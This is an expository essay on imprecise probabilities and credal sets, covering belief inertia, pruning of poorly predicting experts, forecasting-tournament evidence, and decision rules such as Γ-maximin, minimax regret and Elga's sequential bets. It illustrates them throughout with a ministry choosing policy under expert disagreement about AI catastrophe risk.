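As a member's starting probability x goes from 0 to 1, its updated probability also goes from 0 to 1, passing through every value in between. Suppose the evidence is a million times as likely if the claim is true. A member that started at 1% is now almost certain, but one that started at about one in 100 million is now at 1%, and other members fill every value below that. The set therefore still covers the whole range, an effect called belief inertia, which Levi discussed in 1980. Leaving out exactly 0 and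 exactly 1 doesn't help if the set keeps everything between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aron Vallinder has suggested that the problem is quite general. It can arise even when no one is certain of anything. For example, a very inclusive set might contain someone who treats a coin as if she had already seen it land heads once and tails a million times. After 1,000 heads in a row, she gives another head only about a 0.1% chance. A longer run of heads would eventually persuade her, but for a run of any length, the set contains someone who would still expect tails.

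Walley wasn't troubled by this because he thought complete ignorance was a trivial state and that we shouldn't expect a model of it to be useful. He recommended sets that are nearly as wide but leave out the extremes. Susanna Rinard similarly argues that a set containing every probability is never a legitimate state of belief. Castro and Hart instead use inertia to argue against the view that a person's set should contain every starting probability consistent with her evidence, because that rule lets in all the members that barely respond to new evidence. Another option is to change the updating rule so that it removes members that gave the evidence an extremely small probability, though according to the encyclopedia this still needs working out.

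A set built from a panel avoids complete inertia as long as nobody answers 0% or 100%, because it contains a finite number of estimates and enough evidence can move them all. The sceptic and the concerned expert came within five percentage points of each other after seven pieces of alarming evidence. But a panel's set can still move very slowly. The estimates of all 22 people in the adversarial collaboration ran from 0.0001% to 55%. After the same seven pieces, their interval would run from 1.6% to almost 100%, and after ten its lower end would have reached only 51%. Those ten pieces together would be about a million times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, which is far stronger evidence than anyone expects to get, and the calculation assumes that all 22 people would agree on how to read it.

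## Should experts who predicted badly be dropped from the set?

Conditioning moves a set slowly partly because it keeps experts whose predictions failed. Suppose the sceptic at 0.12% and the concerned expert at 20% had also forecast whether an AI system would reach a certain milestone this year, with the sceptic giving it 5% and the concerned expert 60%, and the system reached it. If both think the milestone has no bearing on catastrophe, neither changes their estimate, and conditioning leaves the interval at 0.12–20%.

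An onlooker may still feel that the concerned expert has earned more trust. Pruning reflects this by removing members of the set that predicted the evidence badly. A rule that drops anyone who gave the outcome less than a tenth of the highest probability would remove the sceptic, since 5/60 is about 0.08.

A Bayesian mixture instead treats the experts as rival hypotheses. With starting weights of one half each, Bayes' rule gives the concerned expert a new weight of

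(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 92.3%.

The sceptic keeps the other 7.7%, so the probability of catastrophe is 0.923 × 20% + 0.077 × 0.12%, or about 18.5%.

| Response | Milestone reached | Milestone missed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.12–20% | 0.12–20% |
| Pruning the plain set | 20% | 0.12% and 20% |
| Pruning the convex hull | 3.7–20% | 0.12–20% |
| Mixture, equal starting weights | 18.5% | 6.0% |

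Pruning gives different bounds for the plain set and the hull, which conditioning never does. An average that gives the concerned expert just under 2% of the weight assigned the milestone a probability of 6%, barely enough to avoid being pruned. Updating on the milestone then raises that expert's share of the average to 18%, which produces the 3.7%.

Both pruning and the mixture raise the estimated probability of catastrophe because of an event that neither expert considers relevant to it. This happens because both methods give more weight to an expert's view on catastrophe if that expert forecast the milestone well.

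### The pruning rules

The strictest rule keeps only the members of the set that gave the evidence the highest probability, and updates those. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this maximum-likelihood rule from axioms about preferences. If no two experts on a panel gave the same forecast, the rule leaves only one of them after a single question.

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, use a softer rule in a model of investors who plan for the worst case. It keeps a member p after evidence E if

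p(E) ≥ α × (the highest probability that any member gave E),

where α is a threshold above 0 and no higher than 1. Setting α to 1 gives the maximum-likelihood rule, and the example above used 0.1. As α approaches zero, the rule approaches conditioning. For two experts with equal starting weights, a threshold of 0.1 drops anyone whose weight in the mixture would fall below one eleventh, or about 9%. Pruning in effect rounds the sceptic's 7.7% down to nothing.

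The philosopher Seamus Bradley proposed much the same test, known as the α-cut, to overcome belief inertia. A member whose opinion barely changes after a long run of heads also gave that run almost no chance, so the test removes her. In Bradley's handout *Coherence, Learning and Invariance*, a very inclusive set of opinions about a coin narrows roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. According to the abstract of his *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong*, the drawback is a weaker form of coherence.

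### An arbitrary threshold

If the sceptic had said 6% instead of 5%, she would have stayed in the set. The plain set would still contain 0.12%, while the mixture would have fallen only from 18.5% to 18.2%. A sceptic who knows the rule can therefore avoid being dropped by reporting a forecast one percentage point higher than she believes.

Conditioning is also discontinuous, at a forecast of exactly 0%. In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo criticises the usual updating rules for such discontinuities and proposes the α-cut as a continuous alternative. In the running example, the α-cut is continuous only for the hull, whose lower bound falls gradually from 3.7% to 0.12% as the sceptic's forecast rises from 5% to 6%.

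No threshold seems safe in every setting. *Learning under Ambiguity* (Heyen, 2014) describes two urns, each with one black ball, one white ball and a third that could be either colour. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in the first urn, and nobody knows what decided it in the second. Someone who plans for the worst case prefers to bet on black from the first urn, where the chance of black is 1/2, because in the second it might be only 1/3.

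Now she draws a black ball from each urn, puts it back, and prunes with α = 0.8. For the first urn, her probability that the next ball is black rises to 5/9. For the second, the draw had a probability of 1/2 under the opinion that the third ball was equally likely to be black or white. The highest probability under any opinion in the set was 2/3. The ratio is 0.75, below α, so she drops the even-handed opinion and every more pessimistic one. The lowest remaining probability that the next ball is black is 7/12, which is more than 5/9, so despite her caution she now prefers the urn she knows less about.

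A threshold α below 0.75 would have avoided this after one draw. But Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, proves that for every threshold above zero, some urn and some run of draws produce the same reversal. He also objects to tuning α to each problem, because Epstein and Schneider meant α to describe the person. He attributes the reversal to the selection of extreme opinions. Pruning the plain set has the same fault, because it leaves only the 20% estimate when an even-handed onlooker would be at 18.5%.

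### Lucky experts

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, object that pruning draws strong conclusions from tiny samples. If a set includes opinions that give heads a probability close to 1, and the threshold is 0.75, a single head removes the opinion that the coin is fair. It even removes an opinion that gave heads 70%, although that opinion favored the actual result. Lowering the threshold helps with coins but not with lotteries. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning, but whichever ticket wins, a sufficiently inclusive set contains an opinion that gave it a probability close to 1.

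In a large panel, reckless experts can outscore a sensible one by luck. Suppose the panel forecasts five unrelated yes-or-no questions whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses. A sensible expert says 50% each time, so she gives the actual answers a probability of 1/32, or 3%. Thirty-two reckless experts each choose a different one of the 32 possible patterns of answers and put 90% on every answer in it. One of them must get all five right, and he gave the actual answers a probability of 59%. The ratio of the sensible expert's probability to his is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 drops her. The five reckless experts who got exactly one question wrong have a ratio of 0.11 and stay.

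A defender of pruning could say that it only selects the experts who have predicted best so far and doesn't imply that the others are wrong. Peden and colleagues respond by asking how the selected opinions then relate to what the person believes. For a panel, the answer could be that the group acts on the selected opinions and believes nothing in particular, but it would still be acting on the reckless experts' advice.

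Some of their other objections depend on how they built their model. The model sets the lowest probability of heads at three quarters of the highest, and separately does the same for tails. After three heads and one tail, the lowest probability is above 72% for heads and also for tails. An optimistic bettor then pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 60 cents for one on tails, losing 20 cents for certain. Bradley's formula doesn't allow this, because it compares the set's members on the evidence already seen and removes the same ones whichever bet comes next.

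Peden and colleagues also find that the interval for heads stays at 75–100% however many heads appear in a row. But a coin with a fixed chance c of heads has a probability of c²⁰⁰ of landing heads 200 times in a row, so Bradley's formula would keep only coins with a chance of at least 99.9%. This casts doubt on their finding, and also on the result of their simulated betting game, in which pruning did no better than conditioning.

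### The order of evidence

Suppose the panel had also forecast a second, unrelated event. The sceptic gave it 80%, the concerned expert gave it 5%, and it happened too. If an organiser drops experts after each event, judging them only on that event, the result depends on which event came first.

| How the organiser prunes, with α = 0.1 | Who remains |
|---|---|
| After the milestone, then after the second event | Concerned expert, 20% |
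| After the second event, then after the milestone | Sceptic, 0.12% |
| Once, on both events together | Both |

The sceptic gave the two events a joint probability of 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, and the concerned expert gave them 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. Their records are about equally good, so dropping either would be a mistake. Pruning one event at a time can also be too lenient. If an expert gives each outcome that occurs half the probability her rival does, her ratio on every question is 0.5, well above a threshold of 0.1, but her overall ratio after four questions is 0.06.

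Epstein and Schneider avoid both problems by going back to the original set after every observation and testing each member on all the evidence so far. An expert dropped last year can return this year if her later forecasts turn out well. A panel can therefore also recover a discarded opinion it later needs, provided the organisers keep a record of everyone's forecasts.

The drawback is that the interval can widen abruptly. A ministry that had been using 20% would return to 0.12–20% after the second event. Epstein and Schneider consider this realistic, because surprising news should sometimes make people less confident. The change would be awkward for a ministry that had already spent the money, but less awkward than relying on whichever expert was lucky first.

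Conditioning may also have order effects. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can make a person's opinion depend on whether she thinks of a new possibility before or after she gets the evidence.

### Plans that fall apart

Before the milestone, the group can already work out that if the system reached it, the sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the other expert would put it at 20%. If someone offers the group a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, and asks it to commit now to buying the ticket for $15 if the system reaches the milestone, the group refuses, because the sceptic would value the ticket at 12 cents. But once the system reaches the milestone, the group prunes the sceptic and buys the ticket for $15, even though it has learned nothing that its plan didn't already allow for.

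In some cases this leads to a certain loss. Bradley gives an example that he owes to Cattaneo. A fair coin decides between a lottery known to be fair and another about which nothing is known. With 100 tickets in each and a threshold of 0.1, it works as follows:

1. Before the toss, every member of the set gives heads, which selects the fair lottery, a probability of 50%. A bettor pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads.
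2. She hears which number won but not which lottery it came from. Some members had been almost certain that this number would win the unknown lottery, so they predicted the result far better than the others.
3. She prunes. Every surviving member now gives tails at least 90%, and this would have happened whatever the winning number was.
4. She pays 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails.

She has spent $1.40 on two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1, so she is certain to lose 40 cents. Bradley notes that a threshold below one over the number of tickets prevents this loss. It is not known whether some threshold always prevents it, but he guesses that one does when the number of possible results is finite. With a million possible results, the threshold might have to be so low that hardly anyone is dropped.

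Peden and colleagues report two other replies from Bradley. One is to accept some incoherence in exchange for faster learning. The other is to deny that someone who finds each bet acceptable must also accept the whole series, so the bettor could decline the second ticket because she holds the first. Peden and colleagues point out that she then has to remember her earlier choices, whereas someone with a single probability function who updates by Bayes' rule avoids such losses even if she forgets what she chose. Ministries keep records, so remembering earlier choices seems a mild requirement for them.

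Economists have also looked for less drastic rules. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* starts from one main opinion and revises it within a set of plausible ones, aiming to keep behaviour as consistent over time as possible. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes giving up only the beliefs held with less confidence, and includes conditioning and the maximum-likelihood rule as special cases. Both approaches need more information than a list of the experts' probabilities provides.

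The mixture has none of these problems with plans. In the example, its two possible results, 18.5% and 6.0%, average to its starting value of 10.06% when each is weighted by the probability the mixture gave it. The mixture also never drops an expert completely. But it needs starting weights, which a credal set is meant to avoid. If the sceptic had started with 99% of the weight, the result after the same milestone would have been 2.3% instead of 18.5%.

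### Do good near-term forecasts say anything about catastrophe?

All of this would matter little if accuracy on questions about the next few years were unrelated to good judgment about 2100. One of the adversarial collaboration's best near-term questions was likely to close 5% of the gap. That figure measures only how far the participants expected to change their own minds. An outsider could learn more from the answer, but only if it were also evidence of whose judgment to trust.

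Nobody seems to have published scores for the collaboration's two groups, and most of their questions run until 2030. The closest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were less worried about AI than the AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

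| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.43 |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 0.29 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.46 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.27 |

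No single ratio is below 0.1, so pruning on one result at a time would keep the superforecasters. If each group were one forecaster who considered the four results independent, we could multiply the ratios to get about 0.015, and pruning on all four together would drop the superforecasters. But the results are clearly related, since the same improvements in language models contributed to several of them. If we count them as one result, the groups' average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% give a ratio of 0.39, and pruning would keep everyone. Whether to drop the superforecasters therefore depends on how many separate mistakes we judge them to have made.

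The same scores give reasons to doubt that the AI experts simply have better judgment. Specialists in climate technology expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the specialists were further off. People may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made specialists' forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology. Over all the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

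The most direct test compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their long-term forecasts. The correlations with views on various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so an organiser who removed the least accurate participants would have had no reason to expect the remaining estimates to be systematically higher or lower. Nobody can directly test whether short-term accuracy matters for forecasting catastrophe, but these results give little reason to drop people who predicted badly. Removing people also loses some of the benefit of combining forecasts, since the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation.

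More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the ratio of the superforecasters' probability to the experts' will be 0.11, just enough to keep the superforecasters in the set under a threshold of 0.1. If he doesn't, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters' will be 91/99, or 0.92, and both groups will easily stay in. An unlikely event can discredit people who called it nearly impossible if it happens, but hardly counts against people who gave it a modest chance if it doesn't.

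The reason a forecast failed is a better guide than the score alone. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the collaboration's sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. An expert whose 0.12% rests on that assumption should treat unexpectedly fast progress as relevant to the risk of catastrophe. Organisers can ask her beforehand what she would conclude from such progress. If she would raise her estimate, conditioning on the progress will make that change without dropping her. If she wouldn't, and gives a good reason, dropping her replaces her view of how progress relates to catastrophe with the organisers' own. It would also leave a ministry told only "20%" unaware that one of its two experts still says 0.12%.

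## How can a policymaker choose when the set does not give one probability?

A ministry that keeps both experts' probabilities, 0.12% and 20%, in the set still has to pick a policy. The usual method is to compare the policies' expected losses, which requires a single probability.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The ministry can do nothing, which is free. It can adopt moderate measures, which cost 10 units and cut the risk by 40%, or strict measures, which cost 60 units and cut it by 80%. (All of these figures are invented.) If p is the probability of catastrophe without any measures, the expected losses are

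- doing nothing: 1000p
- moderate measures: 10 + 600p
- strict measures: 60 + 200p

Doing nothing is best if p is below 2.5%, moderate measures are best between 2.5% and 12.5%, and strict measures are best above 12.5%.

| Expected loss if p is | 0.12% (sceptic) | 1.7% (geometric pool) | 10.06% (linear pool) | 20% (concerned expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 17.0 | 100.6 | 200 |
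| Moderate measures | 10.7 | 20.2 | 70.4 | 130 |
| Strict measures | 60.2 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 100 |

If a ministry averages the experts' probabilities, the policy it chooses depends on the averaging formula. Moderate measures come out best under the linear pool, while doing nothing comes out best under the geometric pool. A ministry that keeps the whole set needs a different kind of rule, because none of the three policies is best under every probability in the set.

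### Rules that leave the choice open

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. This fits his view of suspended judgment, since a ministry that has ruled out neither expert's probability may act on either, but may not choose an option that isn't best under any of its probabilities. Applied to the convex hull, the rule allows all three policies, because the interval contains both 2.5% and 12.5%. Applied to the plain set, it excludes moderate measures, because the sceptic would do nothing and the concerned expert would choose strict measures. This ministry therefore can't ignore the dispute over whether compromise probabilities belong in the set.

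Elga (2010) explains in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that Levi also lets people narrow the list using further conditions that depend on their values. A cautious ministry might choose the E-admissible option with the least bad worst case, but this rule can give opposite answers depending on what "worst case" means. If it means the highest expected loss, strict measures do best, at 100. If it means the worst outcome that could actually happen, doing nothing is best, because a catastrophe could happen whatever the ministry does, and the total loss would then be 1,000 after doing nothing but 1,060 after strict measures.

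Walley favoured a more permissive rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if some single rival is better under every probability in the set. This fits his reading of the bounds as buying and selling prices, since a person should exchange one option for another only if she expects to gain under every probability she takes seriously. Depending on the probability, replacing inaction with moderate measures could raise the expected loss by as much as 9.5 or reduce it by as much as 70, so the ministry has no settled preference between them. Neither policy is better under every probability in the other pairs either, so maximality keeps all three policies on either set.

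Maximality can keep an option that is not the best at any probability. If moderate measures cost 40 units instead of 10, they would beat strict measures below 5% and inaction above 10%, but they would never beat both. At 7.5%, for example, they would have an expected loss of 85, compared with 75 for each of the others. E-admissibility would exclude them even on the hull. Maximality would keep them because it compares options only in pairs, and neither alternative beats them at every probability in the set. A ministry seems to have little reason to keep them, since at every probability at least one of the other options has a lower expected loss.

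In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler ranks the common rules by strictness. The most permissive is interval dominance, which excludes an option only if its best expected value is worse than some rival's worst, so it can keep a plainly wasteful option. Suppose a badly run version of the strict measures costs 90 units and has the same effect as the efficient version. Its expected loss is 30 units higher at every probability. But that loss ranges from 90.2 to 130, and the lowest figure is below the efficient version's highest, which is 100. Interval dominance therefore keeps the wasteful version, while E-admissibility and maximality exclude it.

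Jon Williamson objects that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis because they leave so many options incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is a reason to use them, since people sometimes have no grounds for ranking two options and a model should be able to show it. That is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't help a minister who asks which option to choose. In this decision, the permissive rules exclude none of the options when applied to the hull.

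### Rules that pick one option

Under Γ-maximin, where Γ (the Greek letter gamma) stands for the set, the policymaker chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. The options' worst expected losses are 200, 130 and 100, so the policymaker chooses strict measures, which have the lowest.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known defence in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if she had a set of probabilities and planned for the worst one. The most distinctive condition is that a person who likes two options equally never likes a mixture of them less, since a mixture can serve as a hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow are both ambiguous, but half of each wins half the prize with a known probability of two thirds. This condition makes sense of the cautious pattern in Ellsberg's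 example. The theorem gives less support to a ministry that applies the rule to a panel, because it derives the set from the person's own choices and doesn't imply that she should use the experts' numbers as her set.

Another drawback of Γ-maximin is that the ministry ignores the sceptic. It would choose strict measures whether the interval was 0.12–20% or 19–20%. The choice here depends only on whether the upper probability exceeds 12.5%, so one extreme expert can decide it. A variant by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin reduces this danger by giving each member of the set a degree of reliability and taking the worst case only among those that are reliable enough. The ministry would then have to decide how reliable is enough. Under Γ-maximax, the optimistic counterpart, the ministry would choose the option whose best case is best, which means ignoring the concerned expert and doing nothing.

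Minimax regret uses both experts' probabilities and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret at a given probability is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best option at that probability. Doing nothing has no regret at 0.12% but a regret of 100 at 20%. Strict measures have a regret of 59 at 0.12% and none at 20%. Moderate measures have a regret of 9.5 at 0.12% and 30 at 20%, so the rule picks them. The plain set and the hull give the same answer because each option's regret is largest at one end of the interval.

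Leonard Savage proposed this rule for groups whose members share the same values but disagree about probabilities. Kyburg and Pittarelli, who call regret "loss", summarise the rule as picking the action that minimises the largest regret any member faces. They argue against the hull with a case in which a weighted average of the members' opinions favours an action that Savage's rule rejects. The ministry's decision supports the opposite conclusion, because Savage's rule picks moderate measures, which are E-admissible on the hull but not on the plain set that Kyburg and Pittarelli prefer.

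A drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy that costs 65 units and cuts the risk by 98%. The largest regrets become 131 for doing nothing, 61 for moderate measures, 59 for strict measures and 64 for the new policy. Under this rule, the ministry should now switch from moderate to strict measures, even though it rejects the new policy and nothing about the moderate or strict measures has changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding proposals to the list.

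### How a single probability comes back

The Hurwicz rule, which is named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, lets the ministry choose how cautious to be. It puts a weight α on an option's worst expected loss and the remaining 1 − α on its best. The scores are

- doing nothing: 1.2 + 198.8α
- moderate measures: 10.7 + 119.3α
- strict measures: 60.2 + 39.8α

The ministry chooses the option with the lowest score. It does nothing if α is below about 0.12, adopts moderate measures if α is between 0.12 and 0.62, and adopts strict measures if α is higher.

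In this example the rule amounts to choosing one probability. Every option's expected loss rises in a straight line with p, so its best case is always at 0.12% and its worst always at 20%. If L(p) is an option's expected loss at p, then

α × L(20%) + (1 − α) × L(0.12%) = L(α × 20% + (1 − α) × 0.12%).

The right-hand side is the expected loss at one particular probability inside the interval. A weight of 0.12 corresponds to a probability of 2.5%, a weight of 0.62 to 12.5%, and a weight of 0.5 to 10.06%, which is the equal-weight linear pool. A ministry that says it is 50% cautious therefore makes the same choices as one that averages the experts' probabilities, even if it describes α as an attitude and not as a view about who is right.

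Elga makes a similar complaint about the midpoint rule, which evaluates every bet using the probability in the middle of the interval. The interval was used because the evidence didn't support an exact number. It would be strange if the same evidence fixed an exact price for every bet, such as at most $10.06 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe.

The midpoint rule has the disadvantages of using exact numbers, but those numbers do not always form a single, consistent probability function. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows the rule may bet in ways that no rational person with precise probabilities would. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each of three experts gives 98% to a different outcome and 1% to each of the others. Every outcome then has an interval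 of 1–98% and a midpoint of 49.5%. A ministry that prices tickets one at a time would pay $49.50 for a ticket on each outcome that pays $100 if the outcome happens. It would spend $148.50 on the three tickets and get back $100, losing $48.50 whichever outcome happens.

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji took another approach in 2005 with the smooth ambiguity model. It gives each probability function in the set a weight, as a linear pool does, but it also makes large expected losses count for more than their size. The ministry minimises the sum of

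μ(p) × φ(L(p))

over the set, where μ(p) is the weight on p and φ is a curve that gets steeper as losses grow. If φ is a straight line, the result is an ordinary average. If the ministry weights the experts equally and squares their expected losses, the scores are about 20,000 for doing nothing, 8,500 for moderate measures and 6,800 for strict measures. The ministry then picks strict measures, although the equal-weight linear pool favoured moderate ones. With nine tenths of the weight on the sceptic, the linear pool favours doing nothing, but squaring the losses favours moderate measures.

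The model separates how much the ministry trusts each expert from how much it dislikes their disagreement, which the Hurwicz rule combines. As φ gets steeper, the choice approaches the Γ-maximin choice, provided each expert has some weight. But the ministry must specify φ and also assign the weights that a credal set is meant to avoid.

Crès, Gilboa and Vieille's method requires a less exact judgment, because the ministry only has to say which weights are acceptable and then plan for the worst of the resulting averages. If it would give the concerned expert anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight, the highest average is 12.05% and it adopts moderate measures. If it would accept weights up to 90%, the highest average is 18.0% and it adopts strict measures. The ministry switches to strict measures when the highest weight it would give the concerned expert passes about 62%. This is the same figure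 as in the Hurwicz rule, because only that highest weight affects the choice. For the experts who reported ranges of 1–5% and 3–20%, equal weights put the upper end at 12.5%, where moderate and strict measures both have an expected loss of 85.

### Two offers that guarantee a gain

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise credences is acceptable, because it would have to do two incompatible things. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens, so it seems irrational to refuse both. Someone with a precise probability for H never refuses both, because she accepts Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. But if her probability is an interval from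 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in the interval, and a permissive rule lets her refuse both.

The same thing can happen to the ministry. Suppose it must decide whether to approve an AI data centre that would bring in 10 units of tax but add 100 units of damage if a catastrophe occurs. A week later, it must decide whether to spend 5 units on an emergency stockpile that would prevent 100 units of damage if a catastrophe occurs. It knows about both decisions from the start, it learns nothing in between, and neither project affects the probability of a catastrophe.

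| | If catastrophe | If no catastrophe | Expected gain at 0.12% | Expected gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre only | −90 | +10 | +9.9 | −10 |
| Stockpile only | +95 | −5 | −4.9 | +15 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ministry with one probability would approve the data centre if that probability was below 10% and buy the stockpile if it was above 5%, so it would always do at least one. A ministry that follows E-admissibility or maximality may refuse the data centre because of the concerned expert's probability, and a week later refuse the stockpile because of the sceptic's. It then gains nothing, when it could have gained 5 units for certain.

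Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. He argues that permissive rules allow the bad choice of refusing both bets, while rules strict enough to forbid it, such as the midpoint rule, leave no reason for having an interval. He has no argument that refusing both is irrational, and says he can only ask readers to imagine someone doing it.

If the ministry had to choose among all four packages on the same day, every rule described so far would exclude "neither", because "both" is better by 5 units under every probability in the set. Chandler points out that people who are offered the bets one at a time never face a choice between accepting both and refusing both. The premise therefore doesn't follow from the familiar principle that one should not choose an option if another is sure to be better.

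### Looking ahead to the second choice

The most popular reply is that a sensible person would take the second decision into account when making the first. Suppose the ministry follows Γ-maximin and works backwards:

1. If it has approved the data centre, buying the stockpile guarantees a gain of 5, while not buying it leaves a worst expected result of −10. It will buy.
2. If it has refused the data centre, buying the stockpile has a worst expected result of −4.9, while not buying it gives 0. It won't buy.
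3. So approving the data centre leads to 5 units for certain, and refusing it leads to nothing. It approves the data centre, and then buys the stockpile.

Elga concedes that Γ-maximin escapes his argument for this reason. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had already made the point, as had Seidenfeld in letters to Elga. Chandler proves it from explicit assumptions, including that the person is certain she will follow the rule next time, keep the same opinion about H, and remember what she chose.

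The reply works for any rule that gives each package a single score and scores a certain 5 units above nothing. If refusing the data centre would lead to "neither", refusing scores the same as a certain zero. Approving it leads to the higher-scoring of "both" and "data centre only", which scores at least as well as a certain 5. The Hurwicz rule and Γ-maximax are therefore safe too. But Chandler shows that looking ahead doesn't make E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance safe. These rules would allow either decision about the stockpile, so the ministry can't use the rule to predict which one it will make.

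| Rule | Associated with | Choice of AI policy | Could refuse both offers after looking ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, hull | Levi | Any of the three | Yes |
| E-admissibility, plain set | Kyburg and Pittarelli | Nothing or strict | Yes |
| Maximality | Walley | Any of the three | Yes |
| Γ-maximin | Gilboa and Schmeidler | Strict | No |
| Hurwicz | Hurwicz | Depends on α | No |

However, Elga points out that Γ-maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as when it gave the ministry a reason to cancel a free safety test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele also think the rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

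Mahtani (2016) raises a more basic objection in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. She argues that people with imprecise credences typically can't predict their own choices. Suppose you are offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. You might buy it for 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you would waver, and a coin toss or a passing mood might decide it. If the bookmaker lost your betting slip and asked again five minutes later, you might answer differently. Mahtani takes this instability to be typical of imprecise credences. If she is right, a reply that defends imprecise credences by relying on people to predict their second choice ignores a typical feature of those credences.

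For example, the ministry's stockpile costs 5 units and saves 100 if the catastrophe happens, so buying it is like paying 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe. The purchase breaks even at a probability of 5%, which is well inside the interval from 0.12% to 20%, so one would expect the ministry to hesitate.

The objection is stronger for individuals than for institutions. A ministry can publish Γ-maximin as its policy and follow it, which makes its choices predictable. Mahtani allows that a person may deliberately regulate her choices in this way, so she calls instability typical rather than inevitable. But the two decisions here are only a week apart. If they were five years apart, a new minister might have dropped the policy before the second decision, so her predecessor could not have counted on it.

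Mahtani doesn't think Elga's own view does any better. If people can have precise probabilities and still bet erratically, then having them doesn't explain why they wouldn't refuse both bets. If having precise probabilities requires perfectly stable betting, then nearly everyone is irrational, in the same everyday sense in which it would be foolish to refuse both bets. That seems too harsh on people who can't settle on a price for a bet on distant weather.

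### Plans and sequences

Another way to rule out refusing both is to let the first decision constrain the second. Elga considers three versions.

On one proposal, acting narrows the set. When the ministry refuses the data centre, it drops every probability that favoured approval, which leaves 10–20%. All of these favour the stockpile, so the ministry buys it. Elga objects that choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket would then make you more confident of rain, without any evidence about the weather. The objection seems decisive, since the ministry likewise gains no evidence about AI by refusing the data centre.

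Under the planning proposal, the set stays the same, but a ministry that refuses the data centre also plans to buy the stockpile and then does so. Elga objects that the stockpile has the same costs and benefits as it would if nobody had proposed a data centre, in which case the ministry could reasonably have declined it. If the ministry cares only about those costs and benefits, having a plan gives it no reason to act differently. He finds a rule against breaking plans implausible without some further justification.

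This objection works against a person who cares only about money, as Elga's gambler does. Resolute choice theorists, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reject it even there. They argue that people who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want, so it can be rational to follow a plan even when one would otherwise depart from it. Ministries also have ordinary reasons to keep their plans, since suppliers, parliaments and other departments rely on them. The planning proposal is therefore more plausible for the ministry than for Elga's gambler, but partly because the ministry has more at stake than the figures in the table include.

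The third proposal judges whole sequences of choices. A ministry may refuse either the data centre or the stockpile, but not both. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has defended a rule of this kind, which requires all the choices in a sequence to be best under a single probability in the set. Elga objects, as before, that a ministry that has refused the data centre must now buy the stockpile, while a ministry that was never offered the data centre may decline the stockpile, even though both face the same consequences.

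Deciding where a sequence ends is also a problem. Suppose the ministry refuses the data centre, which is best only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 10%, and then adopts moderate measures, which are best only between 2.5% and 12.5%. If these choices belong to one sequence, all later choices in it have to fit a probability between 10% and 12.5%. A few more decisions could narrow this range almost to a point. The ministry would then behave as if it had a precise probability, set by which decisions happened to come first. On the plain set the rule is even stricter, because neither expert would both refuse the data centre and adopt moderate measures.

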